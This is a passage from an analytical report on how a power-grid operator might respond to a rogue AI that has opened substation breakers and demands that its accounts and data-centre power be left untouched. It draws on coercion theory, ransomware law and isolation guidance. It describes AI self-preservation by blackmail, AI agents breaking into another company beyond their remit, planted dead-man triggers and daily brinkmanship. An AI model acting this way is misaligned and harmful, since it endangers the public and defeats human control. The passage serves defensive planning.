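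Chinese superiority raised respondents' estimate of *p* by about 0.40 points on a five-point scale and their estimate of *q* by about 0.18. As the researchers had predicted, greater power made the threat more believable and the promise less believable. When China had kept the earlier deal, the estimate of *q* was about 0.34 points lower, the estimate of *p* was almost unchanged, and respondents were about 13% less willing to resist.

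Overall, respondents who faced a stronger China were still more willing to give way, because *p* had risen by more than *q*. The researchers warn that this may not hold everywhere. Their typical respondent thought China was about as likely to act as not, which left plenty of room for *p* to rise. If the target already believes the threat, they suggest, extra power might add little to it while still undermining the promise. A grid operator that has watched its own breakers open is closer to already believing the threat. The experiment also surveyed members of the public about a dispute over islands, so it is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

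*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) calls the same difficulty the *assurance dilemma*, in which making a threat more credible makes the promise not to carry it out less credible. Pauly uses it to explain how South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran responded to pressure over their nuclear programmes. Libya shows how long the doubt can last. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his programme after 2003, having repeatedly sought and received assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him. In 2011 the United States joined a military intervention against his government, which Cebul and colleagues describe as arguably going back on those assurances.

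The grid operator has one weak reason to trust the AI more than this suggests. Schelling thought that a promise to hold back if the target complies is more believable with a deterrent threat than with a compellent one, because the target can see that the threatener is already holding back. The AI had its accounts before it sent the message and had left the power on. It also closed the breakers after ten minutes. But an intruder that was still taking over substations would have had the same reason to stay quiet, and the AI lost nothing by closing the breakers.

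### The second demand

In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) argues that a state that gives in to one challenger gains a reputation for yielding, which invites more demands. A challenger that recognized this harm would compensate for it by asking for less or offering something in return. In his account, strong challengers tend to underestimate the harm, so their demands fail more often than their strength would suggest.

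His example is the Soviet Union's attempt in 1939 to obtain territory and bases from Finland. Stalin could have accepted Finnish counter-offers at several points. Finland refused his terms, and the war that followed cost perhaps 127,000 Soviet lives. Finland then had to give up more land than Stalin had first demanded. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* adds that more powerful coercers are tempted to ask for more and accept a higher risk of refusal. By that reasoning, the AI's rather small demand might mean that it doubts its own strength. It might also be the first of several demands.

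The effect of repeated demands is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a blackout would cost £100 million and would follow a refusal with probability 0.5, so refusing has an expected cost of £50 million. Suppose each concession costs £15 million, and the AI keeps its word until it comes back with a similar demand, which it does with probability *r* each time. The expected cost of always conceding is then

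£15 million / (1 − *r*).

If *r* is 0.8, this comes to £75 million. Conceding therefore costs one and a half times as much as refusing, although it first appeared to cost less than a third as much. Conceding is the cheaper policy only if the chance of another demand is below 0.7.

In *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (2018), Sechser later tested part of this reasoning on more than 200 coercive threats between states. He found that targets gave in more often to coercers that had limited ability to start another challenge. So the AI's ability to make further threats matters at least as much as how politely it makes its current demand.

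Cebul and colleagues accept that fear of future demands makes targets resist. But where Sechser argues that the target resists to build a reputation for toughness, they argue that it resists because it expects the same challenger to come back whatever the target does. This difference matters for an operator considering a secret concession, because secrecy might keep other intruders from learning that the operator yields, but it can't hide this from the AI that made the demand.

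### When giving way can be rational

One reason to concede is that resistance uses up resources. Daniel Treisman's *Rational Appeasement* (2004) models a state that faces several possible challengers and lacks the resources to fight them all. Fighting the first might deter the others, but it may also leave the state too weak to resist them. Conceding to one challenger can then be the best way to deter the rest. One of Treisman's examples is Britain, which around 1900 settled disputes with the United States on American terms and kept its navy for dangers nearer home.

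A government could be in a similar position if ten utilities received ultimatums in the same week and it had only enough specialists to help three. Letting some operators concede for a few days might be the only way to defend the others properly. But this argument assumes that the ultimatums come from separate AIs. If one AI is behind all ten, conceding at one utility strengthens the same opponent that the specialists are fighting at the others.

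Treisman's reasoning also applies over time, since an operator that concedes now may be better prepared to refuse later. If the operator concedes once and refuses any second demand, the earlier figures with *r* at 0.8 give an expected cost of £15 million plus 0.8 × £50 million, or £55 million, provided nothing else changes. This is slightly worse than refusing at the start. If the operator reduces the chance of a blackout from 0.5 to 0.1 before the second demand, the expected cost falls to £23 million. If the AI instead raises that chance to 0.9, the expected cost rises to £87 million.

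Whether to concede depends heavily on who would make better use of the delay. Conceding electricity for three days could favour an operator that has crews and clean equipment ready to move, but conceding access will usually favour the AI.

Another argument for conceding is humanitarian. If hospitals have no fuel for their generators and the operator can't run the substations by hand, a short concession may save lives that would otherwise be lost for the sake of reputation.

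### Why announcing a refusal may not help

A utility could try to avoid the problem by declaring in advance that it will never concede. *To Bargain or Not to Bargain* (Harvey Lapan and Todd Sandler, 1988) examines such declarations by governments facing hostage-takers. A declaration deters hostage-takers only if they believe it. They may doubt it, because a government that values the particular hostages enough will break its word once they have been taken.

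Edward Cartwright, Julio Hernandez Castro and Anna Cartwright apply this model to ransomware in *To Pay or Not* (2019). The steps are the same for a utility. It announces that it will refuse demands, the intruder decides whether to attack, and the utility then decides how to respond to the demand. By then, the announcement can no longer deter the attack. Suppose the blackout would again cost £100 million, with *p* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.2. Complying is worth (0.5 − 0.2) × £100 million, so the utility gains by granting any demand that costs it less than £30 million. An intruder that can estimate this will attack despite the announcement and ask for £25 million.

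The utility can change this result by making the blackout less likely or less damaging. It can also make conceding more expensive for itself, as a legal ban does by adding a fine to the payment. With a fine of £10 million, the most the utility would pay drops from £30 million to £20 million. The intruder could respond by lowering its price, so the fine would have to reach £30 million to rule out every payment. Penalties for individual directors might be more persuasive.

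The ransomware model only partly fits an AI. In that model, the intruder attacks for the ransom and will go elsewhere if it expects none. An AI trying to avoid shutdown may have no other target that would serve its purpose, and it may not have read the utility's policy or believed it.

### What the law allows

Britain plans to impose such a ban. The government began consulting on it in January 2025, and 72% of respondents supported a ban for public bodies and infrastructure operators, according to Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy*. In July 2025 the government confirmed that it would go ahead, but the proposal was missing from the King's Speech of May 2026, which sets out the laws a government intends to pass. Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won’t stop ransomware. Resilience might* took this as a sign that the plan had lost momentum.

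On 3 December the government revived the ban on ransomware payments, announcing it in the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). The ban would cover hospitals, schools, councils and operators of infrastructure such as power stations and transport hubs. Ministers intend to put it into a National Security Bill, so it remains a plan as of early December 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that the government gave no timetable and did not explain how it would enforce the ban, though other reports mention fines.

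Private companies outside the UK's planned ban on ransom payments could still pay. *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) reports that medium and large organisations would have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it. Officials had earlier wanted victims to get a licence before paying. Under the new plan, victims would disclose a payment only after making it, so the government could not intervene first.

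An exemption from the UK's ban on ransomware payments could matter more than the ban itself to a grid operator with a 48-hour deadline. Rankiteo's *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions* reports that the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised "national security exemptions" at a London conference in December 2025. The Cabinet Office mentioned none when it announced the ban a year later. If ministers keep an exemption, somebody has to be able to grant it overnight, and an intruder that knows about it has less reason to believe that the operator is barred from paying.

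Specialists doubt that the ban will deter criminals. At a workshop the think tank RUSI held in early 2025 for 38 people from industry and government, some participants pointed out that most attackers are opportunists who do not single out Britain. Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils* reports that Jen Ellis, a consultant who serves on the international Ransomware Task Force, told the BBC that a ban might push organisations to prepare better but would have to be much broader to stop the attacks.

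North Carolina has had a ban the longest, forbidding its state and local bodies from paying ransoms since 2021. Panda Security's *UK Government Leads Global Fight Against Ransomware with Public Sector Payment Ban* reports that ransomware hit ten of them in the first half of 2022 and none paid. Attacks have risen and fallen since then, with no clear sign that the law discourages them. But the law does seem to stop payments, which is what would matter to a government worried about financing a hostile AI.

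Neither ban fits the grid case well. The British government describes its ban as a ban on ransom payments, but the AI has asked for accounts and electricity. An operator could probably grant that demand without breaking the law as announced, even though leaving an intruder inside the control system may be more dangerous than sending it money.

Sanctions law already applies to ransom payments. *Ransomware and Sanctions* (2023), guidance from OFSI, the British Treasury office that enforces financial sanctions, warns that paying a sanctioned person can be a crime punishable by prison. Victims that follow its recommendations are more likely to avoid a fine or a criminal investigation. Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024. A government cannot put an AI on a sanctions list, but an infrastructure operator may not know for weeks whether one of those 63 people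 is behind the message. British sanctions cover economic resources as well as money, so giving away computing power might also breach them.

### What assurance an AI could give

A written promise from the AI would be worth little, because it has no record of keeping promises and no court can enforce one. Cebul and colleagues found that a single earlier deal, kept for five years, made a promise more believable, but the AI has only 48 hours to build such a record.

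The AI system could instead give up some of its access. For example, it could hand over a list of every account, key and connection it uses, and the operator could close them one by one. The operator would learn that the listed entries were real, but not that the list was complete. The OpenAI agents that left key material behind in the package store could have listed every account they were using without mentioning that material.

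The operator can check a physical handover more easily. For example, the AI could agree not to react while crews visit ten substations and disconnect the remote controls on the breakers. After that, the operator would no longer depend on the AI's promise about those ten sites. Four rounds would cover all forty substations. In return, the operator could supply the data centre with electricity for another day after each round.

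The AI would have good reason to refuse, since its ability to cause a blackout is the only thing protecting it. After the fourth round, the operator could cut off the data centre without fear of reprisal. Neither side can therefore make a promise that the other would believe. A third party that controlled the data centre's power supply might help, if the AI trusted it, but the government would have to let a system that had just threatened a region keep running. A partial handover might still be worth having, because every substation that crews disconnect reduces the remaining threat.

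The developer could also examine the model itself, which might show whether the AI intends to keep an agreement. But the Hugging Face case shows how hard an AI's motives are to read, and a copy running elsewhere could behave differently from the one the developer examined.

### Talking without conceding

Operators can reply to the AI without conceding anything, and replying may give them more time. But the AI has demanded only that they do nothing, so talking helps only if they are also working to regain control.

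The AI has forbidden interference with some accounts and with one data centre's power. The operator can comply with this demand and still send staff to substations, copy logs from the relays, prepare clean computers and work out how to cut every outside connection at once. Staff should plan this work on phones and computers that have never been connected to the company network, because the AI may be reading their email. It may also act early if it notices the preparations, so the operator needs to be ready to cut the connections at short notice as soon as they begin.

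Meanwhile, the negotiator can ask questions that need answers in any case, such as which accounts the demand covers, how long it lasts, and what happens if a storm cuts the line to the data centre. An accidental outage could look like a refusal, so agreeing on how to report one would reduce the risk of a blackout that neither side intended. The operator can also truthfully say that it needs the government's approval and ask for another day.

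The AI can also use that day to widen its access. The operator probably gains more from the first extra day than the AI does, because it starts with no crews in place and no map of the intrusion, while the AI may have had access for weeks. Once crews are at all forty substations, further delay mostly helps the AI.

During the Soviet-Finnish talks of 1939, Soviet negotiators pointed at a map and repeatedly asked whether Finland might give up particular islands. They wanted to find out how much Finland would concede, and the Finns, as Sechser recounts, refused to cooperate. An AI could question a tired control-room manager in the same way, at any hour and without getting tired. It is safer if the person talking to the AI has no authority to grant access and no knowledge of the technical preparations.

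Some operators may not be allowed to talk to the AI at all. North Carolina's law restricts communication with attackers as well as payment, which makes sense against criminals who want money. But for a public utility facing a deadline from an AI, the same rule could remove an easy way to gain a day.

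## Refusing and calling the bluff

Asking for another day only postpones the choice. If the operator will not leave the accounts open, it has to refuse. It could judge refusal acceptable for any of three reasons: the AI may be unable to black out the region, it may be able but unwilling, or the region may be able to bear the damage if the AI goes ahead. An operator that refuses for the third reason isn't calling a bluff, since it accepts that the blackout may happen.

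Let *c* be the chance that the AI can cause the blackout, and *w* the chance that it would do so after a refusal if it could. The chance of a blackout after a refusal, *p*, is *c* × *w*. With the earlier estimate of 0.43 for *c* and a guess of 0.5 for *w*, *p* is 0.215. If a blackout would cost £100 million, the expected cost of refusing is £21.5 million.

Halving *c* (the chance that the AI can carry out its threat), *w* (the chance that it would) or the damage halves the expected harm from refusing, but each depends on different evidence. Relay logs and site inspections help estimate *c*. Estimating *w* means guessing at the AI's interests. The damage depends on things like how much fuel the hospitals have and how many crews can reach the substations, which the operator can check and improve without understanding the AI. People in a tense meeting can easily confuse the three, so a minister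 may be told that the AI can't carry out its threat when the original judgment was only that it wouldn't dare.

### An empty threat and a real one

In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker sends a website so much traffic that real users can't get through. In early 2016, businesses began receiving emails signed "Armada Collective" that demanded 10 to 50 bitcoin to prevent such an attack. Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from this kind of traffic, reported that April that more than 100 of its existing and prospective customers had received the emails. It could not find any that the senders had then attacked, but victims had still sent them more than $100,000. The senders could not tell who had paid, because they had given many victims the same bitcoin address.

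In August 2020 attackers flooded the website of New Zealand's stock exchange, and the exchange halted trading four days in a row. Press reports linked the attack to a group that had been sending ransom demands to financial companies, sometimes signed "Armada Collective". Anyone who had dismissed the demand because of Cloudflare's findings would have been wrong. The signature didn't show whether a threat was real, since the 2016 senders had borrowed it from an earlier group that did carry out attacks.

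The shared bitcoin address was better evidence, because a sender that can't tell who has complied can't reward them for it and probably hasn't planned to punish the others. This reason for doubt doesn't apply to the AI in the grid case, which can see whether the accounts it named are still open. It has also opened breakers, so the operator's only ground for calling its bluff is that it controls much less than it claims.

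The New Zealand case also shows how a target can make an attack bearable. The flood of traffic didn't reach the trading system. The exchange had stopped trading because companies publish their announcements on its website, and investors would have been trading without being able to read them. After the fourth day, the exchange arranged another way to publish announcements. When the website went down again the following Monday, trading continued.

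### What a blackout would cost the AI

One reason to think the AI won't act is that it would lose most of its leverage by blacking out the whole region, because the operator would no longer have to leave the data centre alone to keep the power on. The AI could limit this loss by blacking out ten substations and keeping thirty in reserve, so a refusal is more likely to bring a partial blackout than a total one.

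The AI would also lose secrecy. Its demonstration exposed how it reached two substations, and opening the breakers at all forty would expose how it reached the rest. Every utility with similar equipment would start searching for the same intruder, and undecided governments would have a much stronger case for severe measures.

In a power cut, a data centre can usually run on diesel generators, with enough fuel for a day or more. But nearby phone masts and network equipment often depend on batteries that last only hours, so the AI might lose its outside connections before it lost power.

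Any of these reasons for an AI not to carry out its threat can cease to apply. An AI with a copy running on another continent doesn't need the local data centre. If a hostile state is behind the message and wants the blackout itself, it won't mind losing leverage. An AI that expects the operator to shut it down anyway gains nothing by holding back. This is the assurance dilemma with the roles reversed, because the operator now has to make a believable promise not to shut the AI down if it holds back. An AI may also weigh the consequences differently than an outsider would. OpenAI's agents took a large risk for a small gain when they broke into another company, largely to learn how a scoring program worked.

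The operator's own progress can remove the AI's reason to wait. Suppose that *c* is 0.43 and *w* is 0.3 on the first day, so *p* is about 0.13. Engineers then close most of the AI's ways in, which reduces *c* to 0.2. If the AI notices and expects to lose the rest soon, *w* might rise to 0.9. The chance of a blackout would then be 0.18, higher than before, even though the AI controls much less. An operator that refuses because the AI has too much to lose should therefore avoid removing the AI's access slowly and visibly.

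### A risk that grows each day

The AI's threat can work even if the AI isn't willing to black out the region on purpose. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling considered threats that would ruin the state that carried them out, such as a threat to start a nuclear war over a distant territory. No sane government would choose that war, but he observed that even a responsible government can't guarantee that it will always act with moderation, so its opponent has to allow for the chance that it will lose control of events. A state can exploit this by taking steps that make disaster somewhat more likely, such as putting its forces on alert, until the opponent gives way.

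*Brinkmanship* means pressing an opponent by raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes brinkmanship as a key argument of scholars who believe nuclear threats can work for more than self-defence.

A small risk adds up quickly when it recurs. If the chance of disaster is 5% a day and each day is independent of the others, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* days is

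1 − 0.95ⁿ.

This is about 10% after two days, 40% after ten and 51% after fourteen. On any single day, the target can assume that nothing will happen and usually be right.

In the grid case, the AI could open one heavily loaded line at the evening peak each day. On most days the operator would reroute the power and nobody would notice, but on a bad day the neighbouring lines would overload and trip, and the failure would spread. This happened without hostile intent on 4 November 2006, when a German grid operator switched off a line across the river Ems to let a cruise ship pass. Other lines overloaded, the European grid split into three parts, and about 15 million households lost power.

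RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5* points out that brinkmanship assumes a strong possibility that a war can begin without anybody deciding on it. Critics of Schelling's theory doubt that wars start this way. Pauly and McDermott stress that leaders still have to choose consciously to use nuclear weapons, and they attribute the element of chance to the leaders' emotions. This objection is much weaker for a power grid, where an overload can spread within minutes without a leader's approval.

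An operator can compare the expected cost of holding out with the cost of conceding. If there is a 5% chance each day of a £100 million blackout, and conceding costs £15 million and ends the danger completely, then holding out has an expected cost of about £14.3 million over three days and £18.5 million over four. The operator should therefore hold out if it expects to regain control within three days. This calculation understates the cost of conceding because it ignores the chance of a second demand.

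Brinkmanship also works less well against a target that can lower the daily risk from 5%. If crews halve it every day by disconnecting remote controls and reducing the load on vulnerable lines, the total risk over ten days is just under 10% instead of 40%.

### The last clear chance

Under the accident-law doctrine of *last clear chance*, when only one party could still have prevented a collision, the law holds that party responsible. Schelling drew from this the strategic lesson that when both sides dread a collision, the advantage often goes to the one that leaves its opponent with the last chance to avoid it. One of his examples is a protester lying in front of a bulldozer. Once the bulldozer can stop faster than the protester can get out of the way, only the driver can prevent bloodshed.

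Under the ultimatum as it stands, the AI has the last chance to prevent a blackout. When the 48 hours are up, it has to decide whether to open the breakers, and anything it would lose by opening them is a reason not to. It could change this by planting a small program in the substations that opens the breakers automatically if the named accounts close or if the AI stops sending a signal. The operator would then have the last chance to prevent the blackout, because closing the accounts would itself cause it. Doubts about the AI's willingness to act would no longer be grounds for refusing, and the operator could refuse only if the trigger wouldn't work or the blackout was bearable.

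Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automating a threat makes it more persuasive. They presented British members of parliament and two samples of the British public with an imaginary crisis in which Russia invades Estonia and makes nuclear threats. In some versions, a computer system would launch the weapons without further human intervention. All three studies gave some evidence that automation made the threats more believable or more effective, though the researchers call it "somewhat inconsistent". In War on the Rocks, they state more firmly that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down.

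Their explanation is that a computer won't consider how damaging or irrational an attack would be unless somebody has programmed it to. That describes a planted trigger well, but not the AI that sent the message, which is bargaining over accounts and electricity and presumably cares whether it keeps them.

A trigger only influences an operator that knows about it, so the AI has good reason to announce one. It has nearly as much reason to announce one that doesn't exist. The operator can look for the program and test a copy of a relay's software on a spare device to see what happens when the signal stops. If the trigger is real, it is on the operator's own equipment, where a technician may be able to disconnect it. It could also go off by mistake when a storm cuts a communications line, which would disrupt the region and ruin the AI's bargaining position. The negotiator can fairly ask what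 would set it off.

An operator might arrange for the AI to lose power automatically if it disrupts the grid. Grids commonly have relays that disconnect blocks of customers when the frequency falls too far, to save the rest of the system. The operator could put the AI's data centre in the first block to be disconnected and tell the AI it had done so. Any large disturbance would then cut off the AI's supply without further orders, and the AI would be the last party able to prevent that. Technicians would have to set the relays on site and leave them with no remote connection, or the AI could change them back. The AI might also regard the new setting as the interference it has forbidden.

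According to Schelling, threats of this kind work only if the opponent understands the consequences and is in control of itself. Neither is certain with an AI system. Only some of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so a warning that persuades one copy of an AI may not restrain the others.

### What nuclear threats have achieved

Nuclear threats are the best-studied case of threats with terrible consequences for both sides. In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) examined 210 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001 that Sechser had collected. Because states sometimes made threats jointly, the collection contains 242 challenger-target pairs, and the challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of them. They counted a threat as a success only if the target voluntarily met every demand and the challenger didn't have to use force.

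By that standard, challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20% of the time and those without them 32%. A statistical model that allowed for other influences, such as conventional military strength, past conflicts and the importance of the issue, predicted success rates of 29% with nuclear weapons and 41% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The raw numbers also rest on less evidence than they appear to, because, as Perkovich (2017) notes in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, three of the ten nuclear successes are the same event, a joint demand by the United States, France and Britain that Serb forces withdraw heavy artillery from Sarajevo.

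In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Sechser and Fuhrmann argued that compellent threats are more likely to work if the challenger could seize what is in dispute by force, or if carrying out the threat would do the challenger little harm. A state can use nuclear weapons to destroy a city but not to seize a province, and using them would turn much of the world against it.

Frightening threats usually fail, but this is a weaker reason to refuse an AI than a nuclear challenger, because the AI differs in ways that favour it. It already has the accounts, so it doesn't need to seize them. Sechser and Fuhrmann list 41 failed threats by nuclear-armed states, and in none of them was the challenger's own survival at stake, whereas the AI may believe that its survival depends on the data centre. Their collection also leaves out demands like the AI's, to keep what the challenger already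 holds, and they accept that nuclear weapons can be persuasive for self-defence. The 20% figure is therefore probably too low for this kind of threat.

Matthew Kroenig reached nearly the opposite conclusion about nuclear advantage. He studied 52 pairs of opponents in crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with more weapons usually made the other back down, according to CNAS's *How worried should U.S. policymakers be about nuclear blackmail?* (2014). CNAS suggests that both findings could be true, because nuclear weapons may be poor tools of coercion in general while superiority might still matter when two nuclear powers are already in a dangerous confrontation.

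Sechser and Fuhrmann blame the data. They report that about 85% of the observations in the crisis database Kroenig used contain no coercive threat. For example, the database counts a 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat because the Soviet Union had publicly denounced the operation, even though the United States hadn't demanded anything of the Soviets.

A deeper problem affects both studies, because states choose which crises to enter and what to demand. If nuclear powers made threats only over the hardest issues, they could fail often and still have great leverage. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked for this and found that nuclear challengers made demands over territory or leadership less often than nonnuclear challengers did, in 51% of cases compared with 72%.

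That check doesn't show how much each state demanded. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva gives an example. A strong state expects to win 80% of a disputed territory in a war, and a weak one expects to win 20%. Neither knows how much its opponent dreads fighting. The strong state therefore demands about 90% and the weak state about 30%, and each demand has an even chance of acceptance. Their success rates are identical, but the strong state ends up with far more land whether or not its demand is accepted. Similarly, operators might often accept a modest demand from an AI, which would reveal very little about the AI's strength.

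### Threats that come as a surprise

Downes and Glaser's *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026) builds the selection problem into its theory. In some crises, both sides have had several chances to give way before either makes a nuclear threat, so states that are weak or don't care much about the dispute have already dropped out. The rest are fairly evenly matched, so nobody can predict the winner from the size of their arsenals, and the outcome depends on the signals they send during the crisis.

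Other nuclear threats surprise the target, which didn't expect to face nuclear weapons when it entered the dispute and so had no chance to stay out because of them. Downes and Glaser expect a large nuclear advantage to help the challenger in such cases, because the target has to take that advantage into account all at once.

In *Compelling with the Bomb?*, an earlier draft of the article, Downes and Glaser count only ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945 and judge that three at least partly succeeded. They classify four of the ten as surprise threats, and two of those worked, compared with one of the other six. The successful surprises were the American threat to Japan in 1945 and the Cuban missile crisis, though the crisis also had features of the slower kind. Ten cases are too few to establish a success rate, and historians still disagree about how much Japan's surrender was due to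 the atomic bombs and how much to the Soviet invasion of Manchuria.

During the Suez crisis of 1956, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, hinted at rocket attacks on Britain and France that his country couldn't yet carry out. Both governments thought he was bluffing, and most scholars think they stopped their invasion of Egypt because of American economic pressure rather than the Soviet threat.

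The AI's demonstration looks like a surprise. The operator learned about the dispute and the AI's control of two substations from the same message, so it hadn't already weighed the AI's strength and decided to stay in the dispute. If Downes and Glaser are right, the outcome of a surprise should depend heavily on how much of the grid the AI really controls (*c*), so the first hours are better spent measuring that than guessing at *w*. A utility that has rehearsed this situation and knows how long it could run without its control room will be less surprised.

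A second ultimatum after a refusal would be stronger evidence that the threat is serious, because an AI with little control or little at stake would be less likely to continue. The Soviet Union threatened China twice during their border conflict in 1969. In June, Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites to press China into talks about the border, but China held out. In August, Soviet diplomats asked other governments how they would react to a real strike, and the head of the CIA disclosed this. China began evacuating people and industry from its big cities, and in October it agreed to negotiate, though it conceded little in the talks.

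During the Berlin crises, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev demanded in 1958 that Western forces leave West Berlin, then repeatedly extended his deadlines and finally dropped them. American officials concluded that he would not act and refused his demand. An AI that postpones its own deadline gives similar evidence of weakness, unless the operator had asked for more time.

### What to say when refusing

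The AI demands inaction, so the operator can refuse by acting. Announcing the refusal a day ahead gives the AI a day to prepare, so it is usually better to let the AI find out when its accounts are closed.

If the operator has to answer sooner, it can reply briefly that it won't agree to leave the accounts open, that the channel remains available, and what will happen to the data centre if the power fails. It shouldn't say "you're bluffing", because an AI that had been content to wait might then act to prove otherwise. The operator also shouldn't explain why it thinks the AI is weak. If it says that engineers have found only six compromised substations, the AI learns what they have found and can infer what they have missed.

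The reply should also leave the AI something to lose. Schelling recalls that the Greek commander Xenophon, when he had to attack a hill, left the defenders a way to escape. A promise to erase the AI whatever it does would leave it nothing to gain by holding off the blackout. The operator could instead offer to power the data centre for a stated period if the grid stays up, although that is a partial concession.

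Public statements need the same precision. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, argues that the less precise people are about nuclear threats, the more fear a manipulator can create. Announcing that "a superintelligence has seized the grid" helps the intruder frighten people. The statement "Somebody opened breakers at two substations for ten minutes, and we are checking the other 38" is less frightening and closer to what the operator knows.

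If the operator announces that the grid is safe and the power goes out that night, people will be slower to believe its advice about drinking water or its estimate of when power will return. Hospitals, water companies and households with medical equipment need an honest warning before the deadline, even if the operator thinks a blackout is unlikely. The warning will probably leak, so the operator should have its public statement ready before it makes the first call and assume that the AI will read it.

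## Isolating the infrastructure and running it by hand

A refusal leaves the AI in control of any substations it really holds. Isolation is an attempt to take that control away while keeping the power on. If it works, the AI's commands can't reach the breakers, so the operator no longer has to guess whether the AI would carry out its threat.

In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its American and other partners published *CI Fortify*, detailed guidance for utilities on isolating vital systems. It has six steps, and a utility needs to take most of them before an attack.

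### The six steps

The operator starts by identifying its vital systems, the smallest set of equipment and networks that can still deliver the service. For the transmission company, these would include the control-room software, the relays and breakers, and the lines that carry commands between them, but not the billing system.

It then identifies its critical customers, such as military bases and lifeline services, and sets a target for what they must receive. Suppose the region uses 3,000 megawatts on a winter evening and its critical customers need 600. If twelve of the forty substations can carry those 600 megawatts, the operator can send its first crews to those twelve. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Nick Andersen, acting head of the American cyber defence agency CISA, said energy companies can supply one customer ahead of another when capacity is short, but water systems don't work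 that way.

In the third step, the operator sorts its machines into groups that are about equally vital and equally exposed to attack, so that it can put barriers between the groups. In the fourth step, it maps every connection into the vital systems, including those from office networks, cloud services and other utilities, and the remote access that vendors keep for emergencies. For each connection, the operator records who owns it, what data it carries and how long the service can run without it.

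The fifth step is to build points where staff can physically break those connections. This depends on first separating the networks, so that vital and ordinary systems share no switches, routers or computers. Otherwise, the switch that staff want to unplug may also carry the commands to the substations.

A grid is hard to isolate because its sites are far apart and often communicate over a phone company's lines. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) accepts that full physical isolation of a grid may not be feasible. It recommends dedicated optical fibres where possible and strong encryption elsewhere, on the assumption that the phone company's network may be hostile. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026), a notice from the American water industry's security centre, also says that many utilities can't physically isolate every site.

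Finally, the operator writes an isolation plan, tests it and keeps a paper copy, which an intruder can't alter or delete.

An operator that starts only when the AI's message arrives has time to make a rough list and map and to pull out cables, but not to lay new fibre or separate networks that have shared equipment for twenty years. When CISA launched its own version of the programme in May 2026, it described isolation and recovery as goals that could reduce the threat "within the next few years", and it had only just begun pilot assessments of American operators.

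### The five-stage plan

The guidance illustrates the sixth step with a fictional transmission company that cuts its connections in five stages as the threat worsens. The stages fit the grid case closely.

| Stage | What the company cuts | Effect in the grid case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote workers' access to OT | Closes the AI's accounts if they use this route, which breaks its terms |
| 2 | Remote access to OT from the company's own premises | An intruder on an office computer loses the same kind of access |
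| 3 | All connections between OT and other networks | Closes the office-to-plant path |
| 4 | Less important links to other companies' OT | Removes some routes through neighbouring utilities, along with some of their data |
| 5 | Everything else that links the vital systems to the outside | The control room loses its live link to the body that balances the wider grid |

The company is supposed to set *trigger criteria*, conditions written down in advance that start a given stage. It might begin stage 1 after a government warning about its type of controller, stage 3 after an unexplained login to OT, and stage 5 after any breaker operation that staff can't account for. In the grid case, the demonstration would meet the stage 5 condition, so the company would go straight to that stage without first meeting to discuss whether the AI is serious.

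Even stage 5 normally leaves the control room connected to the substations, because both are vital systems inside the isolated zone. This isolation is enough if the AI was sending its commands from outside, but if it has left a program on a control-room server, that program can still reach all forty substations.

### What stops working when the links are cut

Cutting the network links doesn't by itself cause a power outage. A closed breaker stays closed until something opens it, and an analyst at the security training organisation SANS had seen many utilities temporarily lose their SCADA systems without an outage. The problems arise when vital systems depend on services from other networks.

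Logins may fail first if the control-room computers check passwords against a server at head office that they can no longer reach. Computers also use shared name services to find each other, so a console that loses these services might not find a server in the next room. Without a common time signal, clocks drift apart, and engineers can no longer match relay logs to the millisecond to trace what the AI did. The digital certificates that machines use to identify themselves can expire. Backup copies and equipment settings may be stored outside the isolated network, where operators can't reach them.

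Once systems are isolated, vendors can't connect remotely to fix faults, so the operator needs contracts that require vendors' engineers to come to the site. CISA has also asked suppliers to look for software licences tied to server connections that could prevent an operator from isolating its systems, TechInformed reports. A program that has to check its licence online might not restart.

The control room also loses the schedules showing how much power to expect and the readings from neighbouring companies' lines. Staff have to get these by phone. The figures will be minutes old when they arrive, which makes it harder to spot an overload before it spreads.

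*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published by Britain's NCSC in January 2026 with help from seven agencies in six other countries, advises operators to exempt data flows from isolation if losing them could create unsafe conditions or a national problem. A *data diode*, a device whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction, could keep sending the grid's readings to the balancing body while blocking any commands sent back. Staff have to set it up well in advance, because many protocols need a reply and stop working without one.

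The NCSC also describes a much more limited form of isolation, in which the operator disconnects a single service, such as one vendor's remote access, and leaves the rest running. This disrupts operations least, but it helps only if the operator knows which route the AI is using and the AI has no other.

The best way to find hidden dependencies is to test the plan. The Australian guidance recommends isolating all the vital systems together, because testing just one may miss a dependency. For example, the control room might pass a test on its own because it still gets the time from a substation network that nobody has disconnected.

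### Staff, fuel and radios

In *manual operation*, staff on site run the equipment without remote or automatic control. At a substation, a crew switches the breakers to local control so that the control room can't operate them remotely, then opens or closes them on spoken instructions. The crew also reads the meters and reports the figures, and somebody in the control room updates the grid diagram by hand. Protective relays usually have to stay in service, because no person can react quickly enough to an electrical fault. Crews can still disconnect the relays from the network and compare their settings with trusted copies.

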